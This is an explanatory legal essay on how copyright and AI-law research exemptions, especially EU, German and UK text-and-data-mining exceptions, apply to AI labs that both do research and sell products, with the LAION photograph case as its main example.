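# Research and commercial exemptions in AI law when labs do both

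## Research exemptions and labs that are also businesses

Many laws that apply to artificial intelligence are less strict about research than about business. EU copyright law lets universities copy works in bulk to analyse them. The EU AI Act, the Union's general statute on AI, does not cover some systems while they are used only for science. Data protection law relaxes several duties for researchers, and some lawmakers want to protect people who test AI systems for dangerous flaws. A research exemption is any legal rule that removes or reduces a duty because an activity is research or is non-commercial.

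Research exemptions work best when researchers and businesses are different people, but in AI they are often the same. A hybrid lab is an AI developer, or a group of linked bodies, that does scientific research and also sells products or services. Most of the famous developers are hybrid labs. Courts and regulators therefore have to work out whether an exemption can still separate research from commerce when one organisation does both, and whether a company could obtain a researcher's privileges just by arranging its affairs cleverly.

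### What an exemption does and why legislators grant it

Copyright gives authors and publishers the right to decide who may copy their work. A copyright exception allows a defined use without their permission. A regulatory exclusion goes further by taking an activity or product outside all or part of a statute, so duties such as documentation or risk assessment do not apply.

The copyright exceptions that matter most for AI concern text and data mining (TDM). Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines TDM broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns. A historian who runs software over a million newspaper pages to see when a word changed meaning is mining them. Nobody owns the facts she finds, but her software usually has to copy the pages first,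 for example to convert them into a uniform format, and copyright covers that copying. Unless an exception applies, she needs the newspapers' consent.

Three arguments support letting her go ahead without it. The first is that her results benefit other people. Anyone can use a published finding without paying the person who found it, so researchers collect only a small part of the value they create. The European Union argued that mining supports innovation and helps the research community, and that Europe's competitive position in research would suffer if the law stayed unclear.

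The second argument is that researchers can rarely pay for licences. A large mining project may use works from thousands of rightholders, and a university department has no sales revenue to pay them with. The directive's preamble, though, emphasizes problems of permission and legal certainty more than price. Researchers with lawful access to articles, for example through a library subscription, could find that the licence terms ruled out mining, and the older research exceptions were optional for member states.

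The third argument, which legislators relied on heavily, is that the harm to markets is small. Recital 17 of the directive calls any potential harm to rightholders "minimal" because only bodies carrying out scientific research may use the exception, and it concludes that member states should not compensate them. That reasoning depends on who holds the copies and how they are later used. It looks much weaker if the copies are used to train a commercial image generator that competes with the photographers who took the pictures. The argument about licences also weakens, since a lab with large revenues can pay for them. The argument from public benefit holds up best, but only to the extent that the lab publishes what it learns.

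The directive also covers data mining by companies. The European Commission's first draft had an exception only for non-commercial research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*. The Dutch delegation then proposed an optional exception that would permit commercial mining on conditions, and the European Parliament made it mandatory. The directive now has two exceptions: the research TDM exception in Article 3, for research organisations and heritage institutions, and the general TDM exception in Article 4, which is open to anyone. Margoni and Kretschmer identify this wider access as the major difference between two otherwise similar provisions.

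Article 4 lets a rightholder opt a work out of the general exception by reserving the right to mine it. For material on the open web, the reservation has to be machine-readable, which can mean metadata or a website's terms and conditions. An opt-out has no effect on the research exception, so a lab that counts as a research organisation mining for science may copy works whose owners have refused. Any other lab has to respect the refusal or buy a licence, and the directive expressly keeps that licensing market open for rightholders.

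### Four questions, and a different kind of test

A court or regulator applying a research exemption may have to answer up to four questions:

- Who is acting? The exemption may belong only to universities, nonprofits or other listed bodies.
- For what purpose? The activity may have to serve scientific research, or at least no commercial end.
- At what stage? A duty may begin only when a developer moves from experiments to supplying a product.
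- How does the result go out? A free or open release may count differently from a paid one.

The exemption in Article 3 of the European Union's Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market covers only research organisations and heritage institutions, and only when they copy works to carry out text and data mining for scientific research. They must also have lawful access to the works, which includes access to anything freely available online.

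The same directive treats teaching differently. Its exception for classroom use is open to recognised educational establishments, but under recital 20, whether the teaching is non-commercial should depend on the purpose of the particular activity, not on the establishment's structure or funding. A private school that charges fees could therefore qualify. Under the research exception, by contrast, the body itself normally has to be non-profit or have a public-interest mission recognised by the state. A hybrid lab would much prefer to be judged by the purpose of each activity, as in teaching.

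Each question has a weakness. A judge can usually tell who is acting from a company register, but founders can create a new legal entity in an afternoon. Purpose is closer to what legislators care about, but it is harder to prove and can change after the copying is over. The stage of development is easy to identify when a developer launches a product on a fixed date, but much harder when the developer uses an unreleased model every day in its own work. Release doesn't show motive, because a company may give away an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) either out of scientific generosity or to draw customers to its paid services.

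Some laws and proposals use none of the four and depend instead on the quality or good faith of the work. In data protection law, it matters whether a project follows the recognised standards of its field. Proposals to protect safety testers usually centre on good-faith research, which is testing to find and report flaws in a way intended to avoid harm, regardless of who funds it. Under this approach, a company's employee can fully qualify as a researcher, and a professor may fail to qualify by ignoring the rules of the discipline.

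### The main hybrid forms

The European Union has long encouraged universities to work with companies. Under recital 11 of the copyright directive, a research organisation keeps its exception for text and data mining when it works in a public-private partnership, and it may rely on the private partner and that partner's tools to do the mining. AI has added organisations in which the partnership is permanent, and others that do both the research and the business themselves.

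OpenAI has changed its form the most. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", strongly encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Amazon Web Services and Infosys, committed $1 billion. Almost any research exemption would have covered OpenAI in this form.

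OpenAI then found that its research cost more than donors would give. In March 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Most of the staff moved to the company, which then had around 100 employees. It planned to work "exclusively" on developing new technology and leave commercial products for later. The nonprofit kept the governing role, some educational programmes and policy work. The research therefore left the charity more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

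OpenAI restructured a second time on October 28, 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit would now be the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company legally required to advance a stated mission and to consider interests other than its shareholders'. The restructuring removed the profit caps, and every owner now holds ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%.

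The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, so its control does not depend on its 26% stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) attribute this power to a special "Class N" share, which would let the Foundation control the board even if it sold all its equity. Both belong to a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, so they are not neutral, but OpenAI's account of the Foundation's special voting rights agrees with theirs. Aguilar and Bracy add that California's attorney general approved the change only on condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit, and that his office had an investigation open in July 2026.

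It is less clear how much the mission restrains the business. The campaign Not For Private Gain, also critical, read the corporate filings and found that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security, and that the Foundation can halt a model's release. The directors probably have no such duty in ordinary decisions about prices, products and publication. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board when the new structure began.

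OpenAI still had this form at the start of December 2026. Musk had sued over its departure from the original nonprofit structure, but in May a jury in Oakland found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the claims without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026). The company remains private. In September, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the new date. The Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing, according to which its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025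 and it gave about $41 million in grants that year. If a judge asks who is acting, the answer depends heavily on which body the judge has in mind, since the charity governs and makes grants while the company trains the models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a simpler case. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, but only OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit when Fortune (2025) compared the two. Anthropic sells access to its models and publishes a good deal of research on how they work and how they fail. Its public-benefit mission does not make it a charity, and investors had expected it to go public in 2026, as Berkowitz and Phifer noted. No part of Anthropic looks like a university, so it could benefit from a research exemption only because of what its staff are doing.

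Google DeepMind has no special corporate form. It is part of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, and it publishes in leading scientific journals. In 2021 it described AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in *Nature*, and released the code and a large database of predictions for free. That same year Alphabet set up a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, to build a drug discovery business on such methods. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it at first withheld the code. After scientists complained, it supplied the trained parameters to academics for non-commercial use only.

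The last form is a nonprofit that supplies companies with data. LAION, short for Large-scale AI Open Network, grew out of the spare-time work of Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he and a small team of volunteers were building the world's largest free AI training dataset, which had already been used to train two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. LAION also has roots in public science. Helmholtz (2023) introduced two of its co-founders, Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti, as researchers at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, and mentioned partners from research and industry. LAION calls itself a non-profit research network and asks supporters for money, computing power or storage. Its Re-LAION-5B dataset has 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

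LAION sells nothing, and *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights* reports that a German court treated its dataset as non-commercial even though companies may train commercial models on it. Critics use the term "data laundering" for arrangements in which a nonprofit collects material under lenient rules and businesses then profit from it. They have raised similar concerns about Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of much of the web.

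### An example lab

Real organisations are awkward test cases, because their structures change and many of the facts are private. An invented lab is easier to work with. Nonprofit N controls company C, much as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, but N also gathers data as LAION does. Between them they do the following:

| What happens | Who does it | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
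| Scraping the web and assembling a dataset | N | Free to everyone |
| Training a model on the dataset | C | Weights free to everyone |
| Building a stronger version | C | Customers pay for access |
| Using the stronger version in research | C | Stays inside the lab, apart from published findings |
| Writing papers and testing rivals' models | Staff of both | Papers and reports of flaws |

Suppose a photographer who had opted out of mining finds her pictures in the dataset. N can reply that it is a nonprofit, collected the pictures for science and charged nobody. C can reply that it never scraped her website and gave its first model away. She may be right that someone has made money from her work without asking, but she will have to show which body did what, and when.

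The description leaves out several facts, some of which could decide a case. C might get the dataset a month before everyone else, or on the same day. C might pay for N's computers. N's scientists might have chosen the pictures to answer their own research question, or because C's engineers needed more photographs of hands.

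## Who counts as a research organisation in EU copyright law

The photographer in the invented case had opted out of mining, but her opt-out has no effect if N is a research organisation mining for scientific research. Her lawyer would therefore begin by disputing N's status. The definition could also matter outside copyright. In *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, Quintais connects it with AI regulation and with researchers' rights of access to data.

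### The definition in Article 2(1)

The EU copyright directive defines a research organisation as a university, a research institute or "any other entity" that meets three conditions. Its main aim must be research. It must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. And no company with decisive influence over it may have preferential access to its results.

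The words "any other entity" make legal form unimportant, so an association, a foundation or even a limited company could qualify. Its "primary goal" must be to conduct scientific research, or to teach in a way that also involves research. Recital 12 of the European Union's directive gives hospitals that carry out research as an example, and counts the humanities as well as the natural sciences as scientific research. But the directive doesn't say how to determine which goal is primary, and a lab's budget, staff numbers and founding documents could easily suggest different answers.

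An organisation needs to meet only one of the three alternatives in the condition about money. According to recital 12, public funding, national laws or public contracts can show that it has a recognised mission. The reinvestment alternative is the most relevant to hybrid labs because it allows an organisation to sell things. An institute that charges industry for laboratory tests can still be a research organisation if it spends the whole surplus on its own science.

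Under the influence clause, an organisation loses its status only if the same company both exercises decisive influence over it and enjoys preferential access to its results. Recital 12 describes decisive influence as control arising from "structural situations", such as being a shareholder or a member. A university therefore keeps its exception when a drug company sponsors one of its laboratories and sees the findings first, as long as the company does not control the university. This is consistent with recital 11, which accepts public-private partnerships.

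It is somewhat unclear whether an organisation is excluded only if a controlling company actually gets preferential access, or also if the company merely could. Article 2(1) requires the organisation to work in such a way that the company "cannot" enjoy preferential access, and Recital 12 excludes organisations whose control by a company "could result" in it. On a strict reading, a company-owned institute does not qualify if its owner could demand early access, even if it never does.

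A research organisation can rely on Article 3 of the European Union's directive only when it is mining for scientific research, so a university that mines the web to improve its student recruitment adverts could not use it. The organisation must also have lawful access to the material, which includes access through subscriptions, open-access licences and free websites. It may keep its copies for research, including to verify results, but must store them securely.

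Rightholders cannot use contracts to override the exception, and every member state must provide it, as ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies of sciences and humanities, stressed in a July statement. A ban on mining in a publisher's terms of use therefore has no legal force against a body that qualifies, though the publisher may still take necessary measures to protect the security of its servers.

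### Section 60d of the German Copyright Act

Germany wrote Article 3 into section 60d of its Copyright Act in 2021. The section covers universities, research institutes and other institutions "that conduct scientific research", if they pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all profits in research or act under a state-recognised public mandate. The main provisions appear in a press release from the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, republished in English as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

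The German text lacks the words "primary goal". Read alone, it would cover an institution that does some research alongside a great deal of other work, provided it met one of the financial conditions. German judges must interpret the section in line with the directive as far as they can, so the requirement probably still applies, but a court that works mainly from the national text can easily overlook it.

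Germany also extended the exception to individual researchers who pursue non-commercial purposes. Section 60d covers them alongside research organisations, libraries, museums and archives, and they need no institutional affiliation. Someone like Christoph Schuhmann, the schoolteacher whose spare-time work led to LAION, could perhaps have claimed the exception on his own.

Non-commercial beneficiaries may share their copies with a defined group for joint research, or with individuals who check the quality of the research. They may not post the copies publicly. This is one reason it matters that LAION publishes links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves.

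The influence clause also changed when Germany implemented the directive. Section 60d excludes a research organisation that cooperates with a private company which "has" decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. A claimant in Germany therefore seems to need proof that the company actually has preferential access. Under the directive, such a company "cannot" have that access, so showing that the company could get it might be enough.

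### Kneschke's photograph

In 2023 Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found many of his pictures in one of LAION's datasets and asked LAION to remove them. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION replied that it held no copies and only maintained a database of links to publicly available images. Kneschke sued in Hamburg over one photograph.

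LAION's reply was accurate about the finished product. LAION-5B, the predecessor of Re-LAION-5B, is essentially a table of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, each consisting of a picture's web address and a description. But LAION had to copy pictures to make the table. According to the Regional Court's judgment (LG Hamburg 2024), LAION held its founding meeting in July 2021. Later that year it took an existing American dataset of image addresses and captions, downloaded the images and used software to check whether each caption matched its picture. It discarded the poor matches and kept the addresses and descriptions of the rest.

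Kneschke's photograph passed the check. LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of it from the website of a picture agency that offered licences for his work. The agency's terms prohibited visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site for any purpose, including scraping. Kneschke wanted a court order to stop LAION from copying the photograph for training datasets, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

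The Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. It found that LAION had copied the photograph without his consent, but that section 60d allowed the copying. The two sides disagreed about whether LAION had later deleted the downloaded file. Pesch (2025), a law professor who published an English translation of the judgment with a commentary, notes that the judges did not discuss how long LAION could have kept it.

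### Why building a dataset counted as research

Kneschke argued that a list of links is not research. LAION's statutes gave its purpose as promoting research, which he argued was different from doing it, and he disputed that it did scientific work of its own. LAION answered that it trained and tested its own models and had publicly explained how it built its datasets so that others could follow the steps. Its paper on the dataset first appeared in September 2022, and other scientific works had cited it 1,403 times by April 2024.

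The judges at LG Hamburg hardly needed this evidence. They defined scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge, and held that a preparatory step counts if it is aimed at later knowledge. Scientists often have to collect data before they can draw conclusions from it. The research does not have to succeed. LAION had published its dataset free of charge, so AI researchers could use it, and the court treated that as sufficient proof of a research aim. The judges expressly left open whether LAION also did research by developing models.

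Companies could use the dataset too, and Kneschke said that some had trained commercial services on it. LAION denied this for two of the services. The court thought the dispute irrelevant, partly because research by companies is still research, even though section 60d does not exempt it. The non-commercial condition depended on LAION's own activity, and LAION gave the dataset away. Some LAION members worked for AI companies, but the court refused to treat those companies' business as LAION's.

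To reach this result, the judges relied on a recital to the EU's 2001 copyright directive, under which the particular activity decides whether research is non-commercial. Section 60d, however, attaches the condition to the organisation. LAION therefore received something close to the activity-based test that the 2019 directive uses for teaching. The judges also observed that Kneschke had not argued that the dataset helped LAION to develop a commercial product of its own. This leaves an opening for future claims against the many hybrid labs that, unlike LAION, have such products.

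### The evidence of company influence

Kneschke's other route was the influence clause. He had some evidence, although the published judgment leaves out the companies' names.

He said that one company had financed the dataset, citing an interview with the company's founder and chief executive. One of LAION's co-founders was the company's head of machine learning operations, and another member was a research scientist there. LAION admitted that the company had supplied computing resources while LAION was being set up, but said that another body had done the same. It denied receiving money from the company or giving the company preferential access. Neither the company nor any of its legal representatives belonged to LAION.

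The other piece of evidence was a chat from 28 September 2021. In Kneschke's account, a LAION co-founder urged colleagues to hurry because they had received $5,000 from someone at a commercial AI provider. The co-founder suggested giving this person the data even if the dataset was not yet ready for the public. LAION did not deny that the chat took place.

The judges held that the wording of section 60d put the burden of proof on Kneschke. Two shared employees did not show that a company had decisive influence over LAION's research, and he had not even alleged that this company received preferential access. The judges left open whether the chat meant what he claimed and whether an offer of early access would be enough, because nothing suggested that the company behind the $5,000 controlled LAION. The personal ties in evidence were with other companies. Kneschke had a weak case for influence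 by one company and a somewhat better case for early access by another, but the clause requires the same company to have both.

This burden of proof makes the clause hard to use, because a photographer is unlikely to have a nonprofit's funding agreements or a record of who downloaded its files first. He might have had a better argument under the directive, which makes the absence of preferential access for a controlling company part of the definition of a research organisation. One could reasonably expect the body claiming the exception to prove that absence. The German legislature instead made preferential access a separate exclusion, and the Regional Court relied on that structure.

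### The appeals

The Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, in case 5 U 104/24. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes the creation of the dataset as a methodical and verifiable procedure aimed at later knowledge, which the judges classed as applied research. They agreed that commercial use by others did not matter, since no private company had decisive influence over LAION. The Federal Court's summary, which CEPIC reproduced, gives as a further reason that LAION's open-source approach inherently makes the results available to everyone, including companies.

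The Higher Regional Court also held that LAION could rely on the general TDM exception. The Regional Court had doubted this because it was inclined to accept the agency's ban on bots as a valid opt-out. It reasoned that a sentence in ordinary English might count as machine-readable if software can understand it. The Higher Regional Court accepted that Kneschke could rely on his agency's opt-out, but found that he had not shown it to be machine-readable in the second half of 2021. LAION would therefore have won even if it had not been a research organisation. Kneschke gets no payment either, because legislators chose not to require it for these uses, as the judges explained in a passage quoted in Heise's *AI Training*.

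The judges allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were important, and Preiss (2025) reported in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals* that Kneschke was appealing. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case, I ZR 281/25, on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report on the hearing, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, so comparing one picture with one caption did not qualify. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining.

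Koch also explained that the court would have to refer any unresolved question about the directive to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which could delay a final judgment for a long time. The ruling was still pending at the start of December. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the German news site Zeitgeistish, gives the ruling date as 17 December 2026. The court may say little about research organisations, because it can decide for LAION under the general TDM exception alone if it agrees that the opt-out was invalid. LAION's status as a research organisation becomes decisive if the court finds the opt-out valid.

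### Rosati's objection

Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar at Stockholm University, objects that readings like this one stretch both "research organisation" and "scientific research" too far. The text of the directive partly supports her. A research organisation's primary goal must be to conduct research, and the Regional Court never compared LAION's research with its other activities. It inferred a research aim from the fact that researchers could download the dataset. By that reasoning, any free data that researchers could use might count as research, including a telephone directory.

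The courts also relied on the free release for several findings. The Regional Court treated it as evidence of both a research aim and a non-commercial purpose, and the appeal judges used LAION's openness to answer the complaint about commercial users. Legislators wrote these as separate conditions. If giving the data away is most of what a lab needs to do to meet them all, a lab that plans to commercialise later can easily start by doing that.

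The usual reply is that open publication gives no company preferential access. Legislators could have denied the exception to research that companies exploit, but they denied it only where a company that controls the organisation gets such access. A stricter rule would also be perverse, because a university that published its data could lose the exception when a company downloaded it, but would keep the exception if it kept the same data private.

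This reply works well for the influence clause but does much less to show that an organisation *conducts* research, because a body can treat every company equally and still mainly supply data. Descriptions of LAION differ on this point. *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes LAION as an association whose purpose is to conduct AI research, while the Federal Court's press release gives its stated purpose as promoting research and education.

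LAION probably deserves to be called a research organisation. It published a paper that other scientists used heavily, and it says that it trains models to learn how training can be improved. The appeal judges required a methodical and verifiable procedure, which is a little more demanding than the Regional Court's reasoning and might exclude someone who only posts scraped files. Rosati's objection is stronger against a later organisation that could cite the Hamburg judgments without having LAION's scientific record. Ostendorff (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, examines how far section 60d covers open training datasets and proposes how to regulate them.

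### Could N and C qualify?

N's chances of qualifying depend first on its main activities. If its staff spend most of their time building datasets and writing papers, research is plausibly its primary goal. If N resembles the OpenAI Foundation, which governs a company and makes grants, the claim is weaker, because funding research is different from conducting it. N's founders could avoid this problem by setting up a small institute that only collects and studies data.

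N can probably meet the condition about money. It gives the dataset away, and it may receive dividends from C as long as it remains non-profit or spends all its profits on its own research. But C sells a model, and it trained an earlier version of that model on N's dataset. The photographer can therefore argue, as Kneschke could not, that N collected the pictures partly to develop a commercial product of its own, though N will answer that the product belongs to C.

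The Hamburg judges refused to attribute companies' business to LAION when the only link was that some of its members worked for them. A parent that appoints a company's directors is much closer to the business. In *Cassa di Risparmio di Firenze* (2006), an EU state aid case, the Court of Justice held that a foundation that owns a controlling stake in a company and actually involves itself in its management takes part in that company's economic activity. It is uncertain whether judges would apply this idea to copyright, but it fits N and C rather well.

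The influence clause helps her less because it applies to companies that control researchers, and here the researchers control the company. The table shows how the result changes with ownership and timing.

| Arrangement | Company controls N? | Company gets the dataset early? | Likely effect of the influence clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| C owns N and gets the dataset a month early | Yes | Yes | N loses the exception |
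| C owns N, and everyone gets the dataset on the same day | Yes | No | N keeps it under the German wording, less certainly under the directive |
| N controls C, and C gets the dataset a month early | Not through ownership | Yes | N probably keeps it |
| An unrelated sponsor gets the dataset a month early | No | Yes | N keeps it |

C gets the same month's advantage whether it owns N or N owns it, but only C's ownership of N clearly triggers the clause. A company that wants privileged data therefore has a reason to put a nonprofit above itself in the corporate structure. The photographer could argue that the clause exists to stop companies from obtaining researchers' rights through a proxy, and that judges should read it accordingly. But Article 2(1) refers specifically to influence "upon such organisation", meaning the research body.

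She would do better to show that C controls N in practice. Recital 12 mentions shareholders and members only as examples, so other structural ties might count. If C's executives could outvote everyone else on N's board, a court might well find decisive influence despite the official chart. Shared directors are more ambiguous, because the overlap does not show which body controls the other. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sat on both boards when its new structure began. C's paying for N's computers would probably not be enough by itself. It would be a harder case if N had to close without C's money, and the Hamburg judges did not have to decide one like it.

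C might also try to qualify in its own right. Article 2(1) doesn't exclude companies or prohibit sales, and a lab that spends all its profits on research seems to fit the reinvestment alternative. This condition places no burden on a loss-making lab, which has no profits to reinvest. A court would probably insist on a binding commitment, for example in C's articles of association, so that C could not use the exception while making losses and then pay dividends once it became profitable.

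Even with a binding commitment to reinvest its profits, C could still enrich its owners, because the directive refers to the organisation's profits but not to its owners' gains. If C puts all its profits back into research and its models improve, its shares become more valuable, and investors can sell them at a profit without receiving a dividend.

C is more likely to fail because of its primary goal. Much of its product development could count as research under the Regional Court's definition, but a company that trains models to sell access to them would struggle to show that scientific research is its primary goal. The Regional Court assumed that section 60d does not privilege research by commercial companies, although it did not consider a company that reinvests all its profits. If C met the primary-goal requirement, it could keep its stronger model inside the lab, provided that no controlling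 investor had preferential access to it, because neither Article 2(1) nor Article 3 obliges a research organisation to publish.

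## When a purpose counts as non-commercial, and laws that do not ask

C would probably fail the EU test for research organisations because its main goal is to sell access to its models, however scientific a particular project is. It might still qualify for the UK exception in section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which is open to anyone, including a company, and depends on why the person made the copy.

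### Section 29A and its "sole purpose"

Section 29A permits a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for a computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". The copy must come with a sufficient acknowledgement, unless that is impossible for practical or other reasons. Using the copy for anything else infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed, and the section also restricts passing the copy on.

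Section 29A does not define lawful access, but the phrase plainly covers a reader with a subscription and probably a visitor to a free website. The owner can still decide whether to sell access and at what price. But once a university has paid for access, the publisher cannot charge it again for permission to mine, because section 29A makes any contract term unenforceable to the extent that it prevents or restricts the permitted copying. This protection also depends on purpose, so a contractual ban on mining that is unenforceable against a historian studying old newspapers still binds a colleague who mines them to build a product.

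Technical barriers are harder to deal with. Section 29A is one of the exceptions listed in a schedule to the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. If a technical barrier prevents copying that a listed exception allows, the user can complain to the government, which may order the copyright owner to make the copying possible. But this procedure does not apply to works that people access online, on demand, under agreed contract terms, which probably includes most electronic journals.

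Stevens & Bolton's *Fair dealing v fair use* dates the non-commercial limit on Britain's research exception to 31 October 2003, when the UK changed its law in response to the EU's 2001 copyright directive. Section 29A, added in 2014, has the same limit. The UK has since left the EU and could remove the limit, but while it remains, the directive is a useful guide to what it means. Under the recital that the Hamburg judges applied to LAION, whether research is non-commercial depends on the activity itself, and the organisation's structure and funding are not decisive.

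The word "sole" is the hardest part of the exception for a hybrid lab to satisfy. The analysis must serve research, the research must serve a non-commercial purpose, and nothing in the section allows for a secondary commercial aim. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) describes the exception as very narrow and suggests that it puts the UK at a competitive disadvantage. A judge would surely overlook some side benefits. A university that hopes a good paper will attract fee-paying students is still doing non-commercial research. But a lab that wants to publish a finding and also use it to improve a chatbot has two purposes on any ordinary reading.

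### Three projects

Suppose a university team mines medical journals for unreported side effects, and a drug company pays for the work. The money alone should not disqualify the team, and what the company gets in return matters more. An unconditional grant looks safe if the sponsor reads the results when everyone else does. A contract that lets the sponsor choose the drugs and gives it first option on any patents looks much less safe, because the analysis then also serves the sponsor's business.

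The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide to the exception, is stricter, saying that the exception does not permit mining for any "directly or indirectly profit-making purpose". Those words do not appear in section 29A, and taken literally they would rule out much sponsored science. A university has good reason to be cautious, since it would have to defend the claim. Under the EU directive, the same team could sign the more demanding contract as long as the drug company did not control the university. British law is therefore stricter than EU law with universities that work for industry, although it is more open to companies.

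Suppose C's scientists analyse news articles to find out why language models memorise some sentences and not others. They publish everything, and nobody has planned a product. C can argue that this is non-commercial research, even though the researchers work for a company. A newspaper would reply that C pays for the project because it expects to gain from it, through better models or easier recruitment. It might add that English law requires directors to promote the company's success, so nothing a company does is entirely non-commercial.

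That last argument goes too far, because it would exclude every company, which Parliament could have done in a few words. C's claim looks reasonable if the team does no product work and releases its results to competitors and colleagues at the same time. It looks weak if C's engineers get the findings first or helped choose the question. The courts have not been generous to companies under the older research exception. In 2007 the High Court refused it to Green Amps, a wind-energy company that had copied Ordnance Survey's digital maps while developing a mapping tool.

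In the third case, a university team trains a model on journal articles to answer a scientific question, and two years later its members start a company to sell the model. Their original copying remains lawful if they had no commercial purpose at the time, but reusing the stored articles to train a commercial version infringes copyright.

But section 29A controls what people do with "the copy", and the trained model may not be one. In November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that an image generator that does not store the pictures used to train it is not an "infringing copy". In *Copyright and AI* (2026), Mishcon de Reya expected the Court of Appeal to hear the case during 2026. If the reasoning is upheld and also applies to section 29A, the new company could sell the model as long as it did not use the articles again. The law would then not protect what the model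 had learned from the articles, which is usually the valuable part.

Alphabet began building a business on AlphaFold's methods in the year DeepMind published them. DeepMind had trained the system mainly on protein data that was free for anyone to use, so it did not have to rely on an exception like section 29A. If DeepMind had trained a similar model on journal articles, Alphabet's intentions when the copying began would have been in question.

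### When purpose counts, and how to prove it

A court applying section 29A has to consider purpose at least twice. The person must make the copy "in order that" someone can carry out a qualifying analysis, so the court looks first at the intention at the time of copying. Every later use must serve the same purpose. If the plan changes, the new use is unlawful, but the first use remains lawful. A lab therefore has an incentive to delay deciding that it wants a product, or at least to delay recording that decision.

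It is also uncertain whose purpose counts. A scientist at C may only want to understand memorisation, while the executive who approved her budget wants a model that newspapers are less likely to sue over. Section 29A refers to the purpose of the analysis, which favours the scientist. But a judge could easily find that the scientist works on C's behalf and that C's purposes include the executive's. There is little case law on this question.

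A defendant who relies on a copyright exception in England generally has to prove that it applies. English courts also usually require each side to disclose documents that damage its own case. A photographer suing in England would therefore be better placed than Robert Kneschke was in Hamburg, where he had to show a company's influence over LAION without seeing LAION's files. She could ask for the grant application, the contract with the sponsor, the product plans and the records of who opened the dataset. People in large organisations often discuss their purposes in writing, and those messages may reveal more than a formal project description.

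All this assumes that the rightsholder knows about the copying. LAION published a list of web addresses, so Kneschke could search it. A company that keeps its training data private may never have to explain its purpose.

### The UK's postponed reform

The UK government has twice proposed a broader exception than section 29A. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022) described a plan to allow mining for all purposes, which the government dropped the following year after the creative industries objected. In December 2024, the government opened a consultation on four options: leaving the law unchanged, requiring a licence in every case, a broad exception with no opt-out, and a broad exception that lets rights holders opt out. It preferred the last option, which resembles EU law.

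When the government published its report on 18 March 2026, it no longer had a preferred option. DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) says the government found too little evidence to justify changing the law and wanted to watch court cases, licensing markets and other countries first. The creative industries strongly opposed both broad exceptions, while AI developers feared that the other two options would make the UK less competitive. According to Mishcon de Reya, requiring a licence for all AI development was the most popular option in the consultation. The firm adds that the government has not abandoned an exception with an opt-out, but is more definite that it does not intend to introduce an exception without one.

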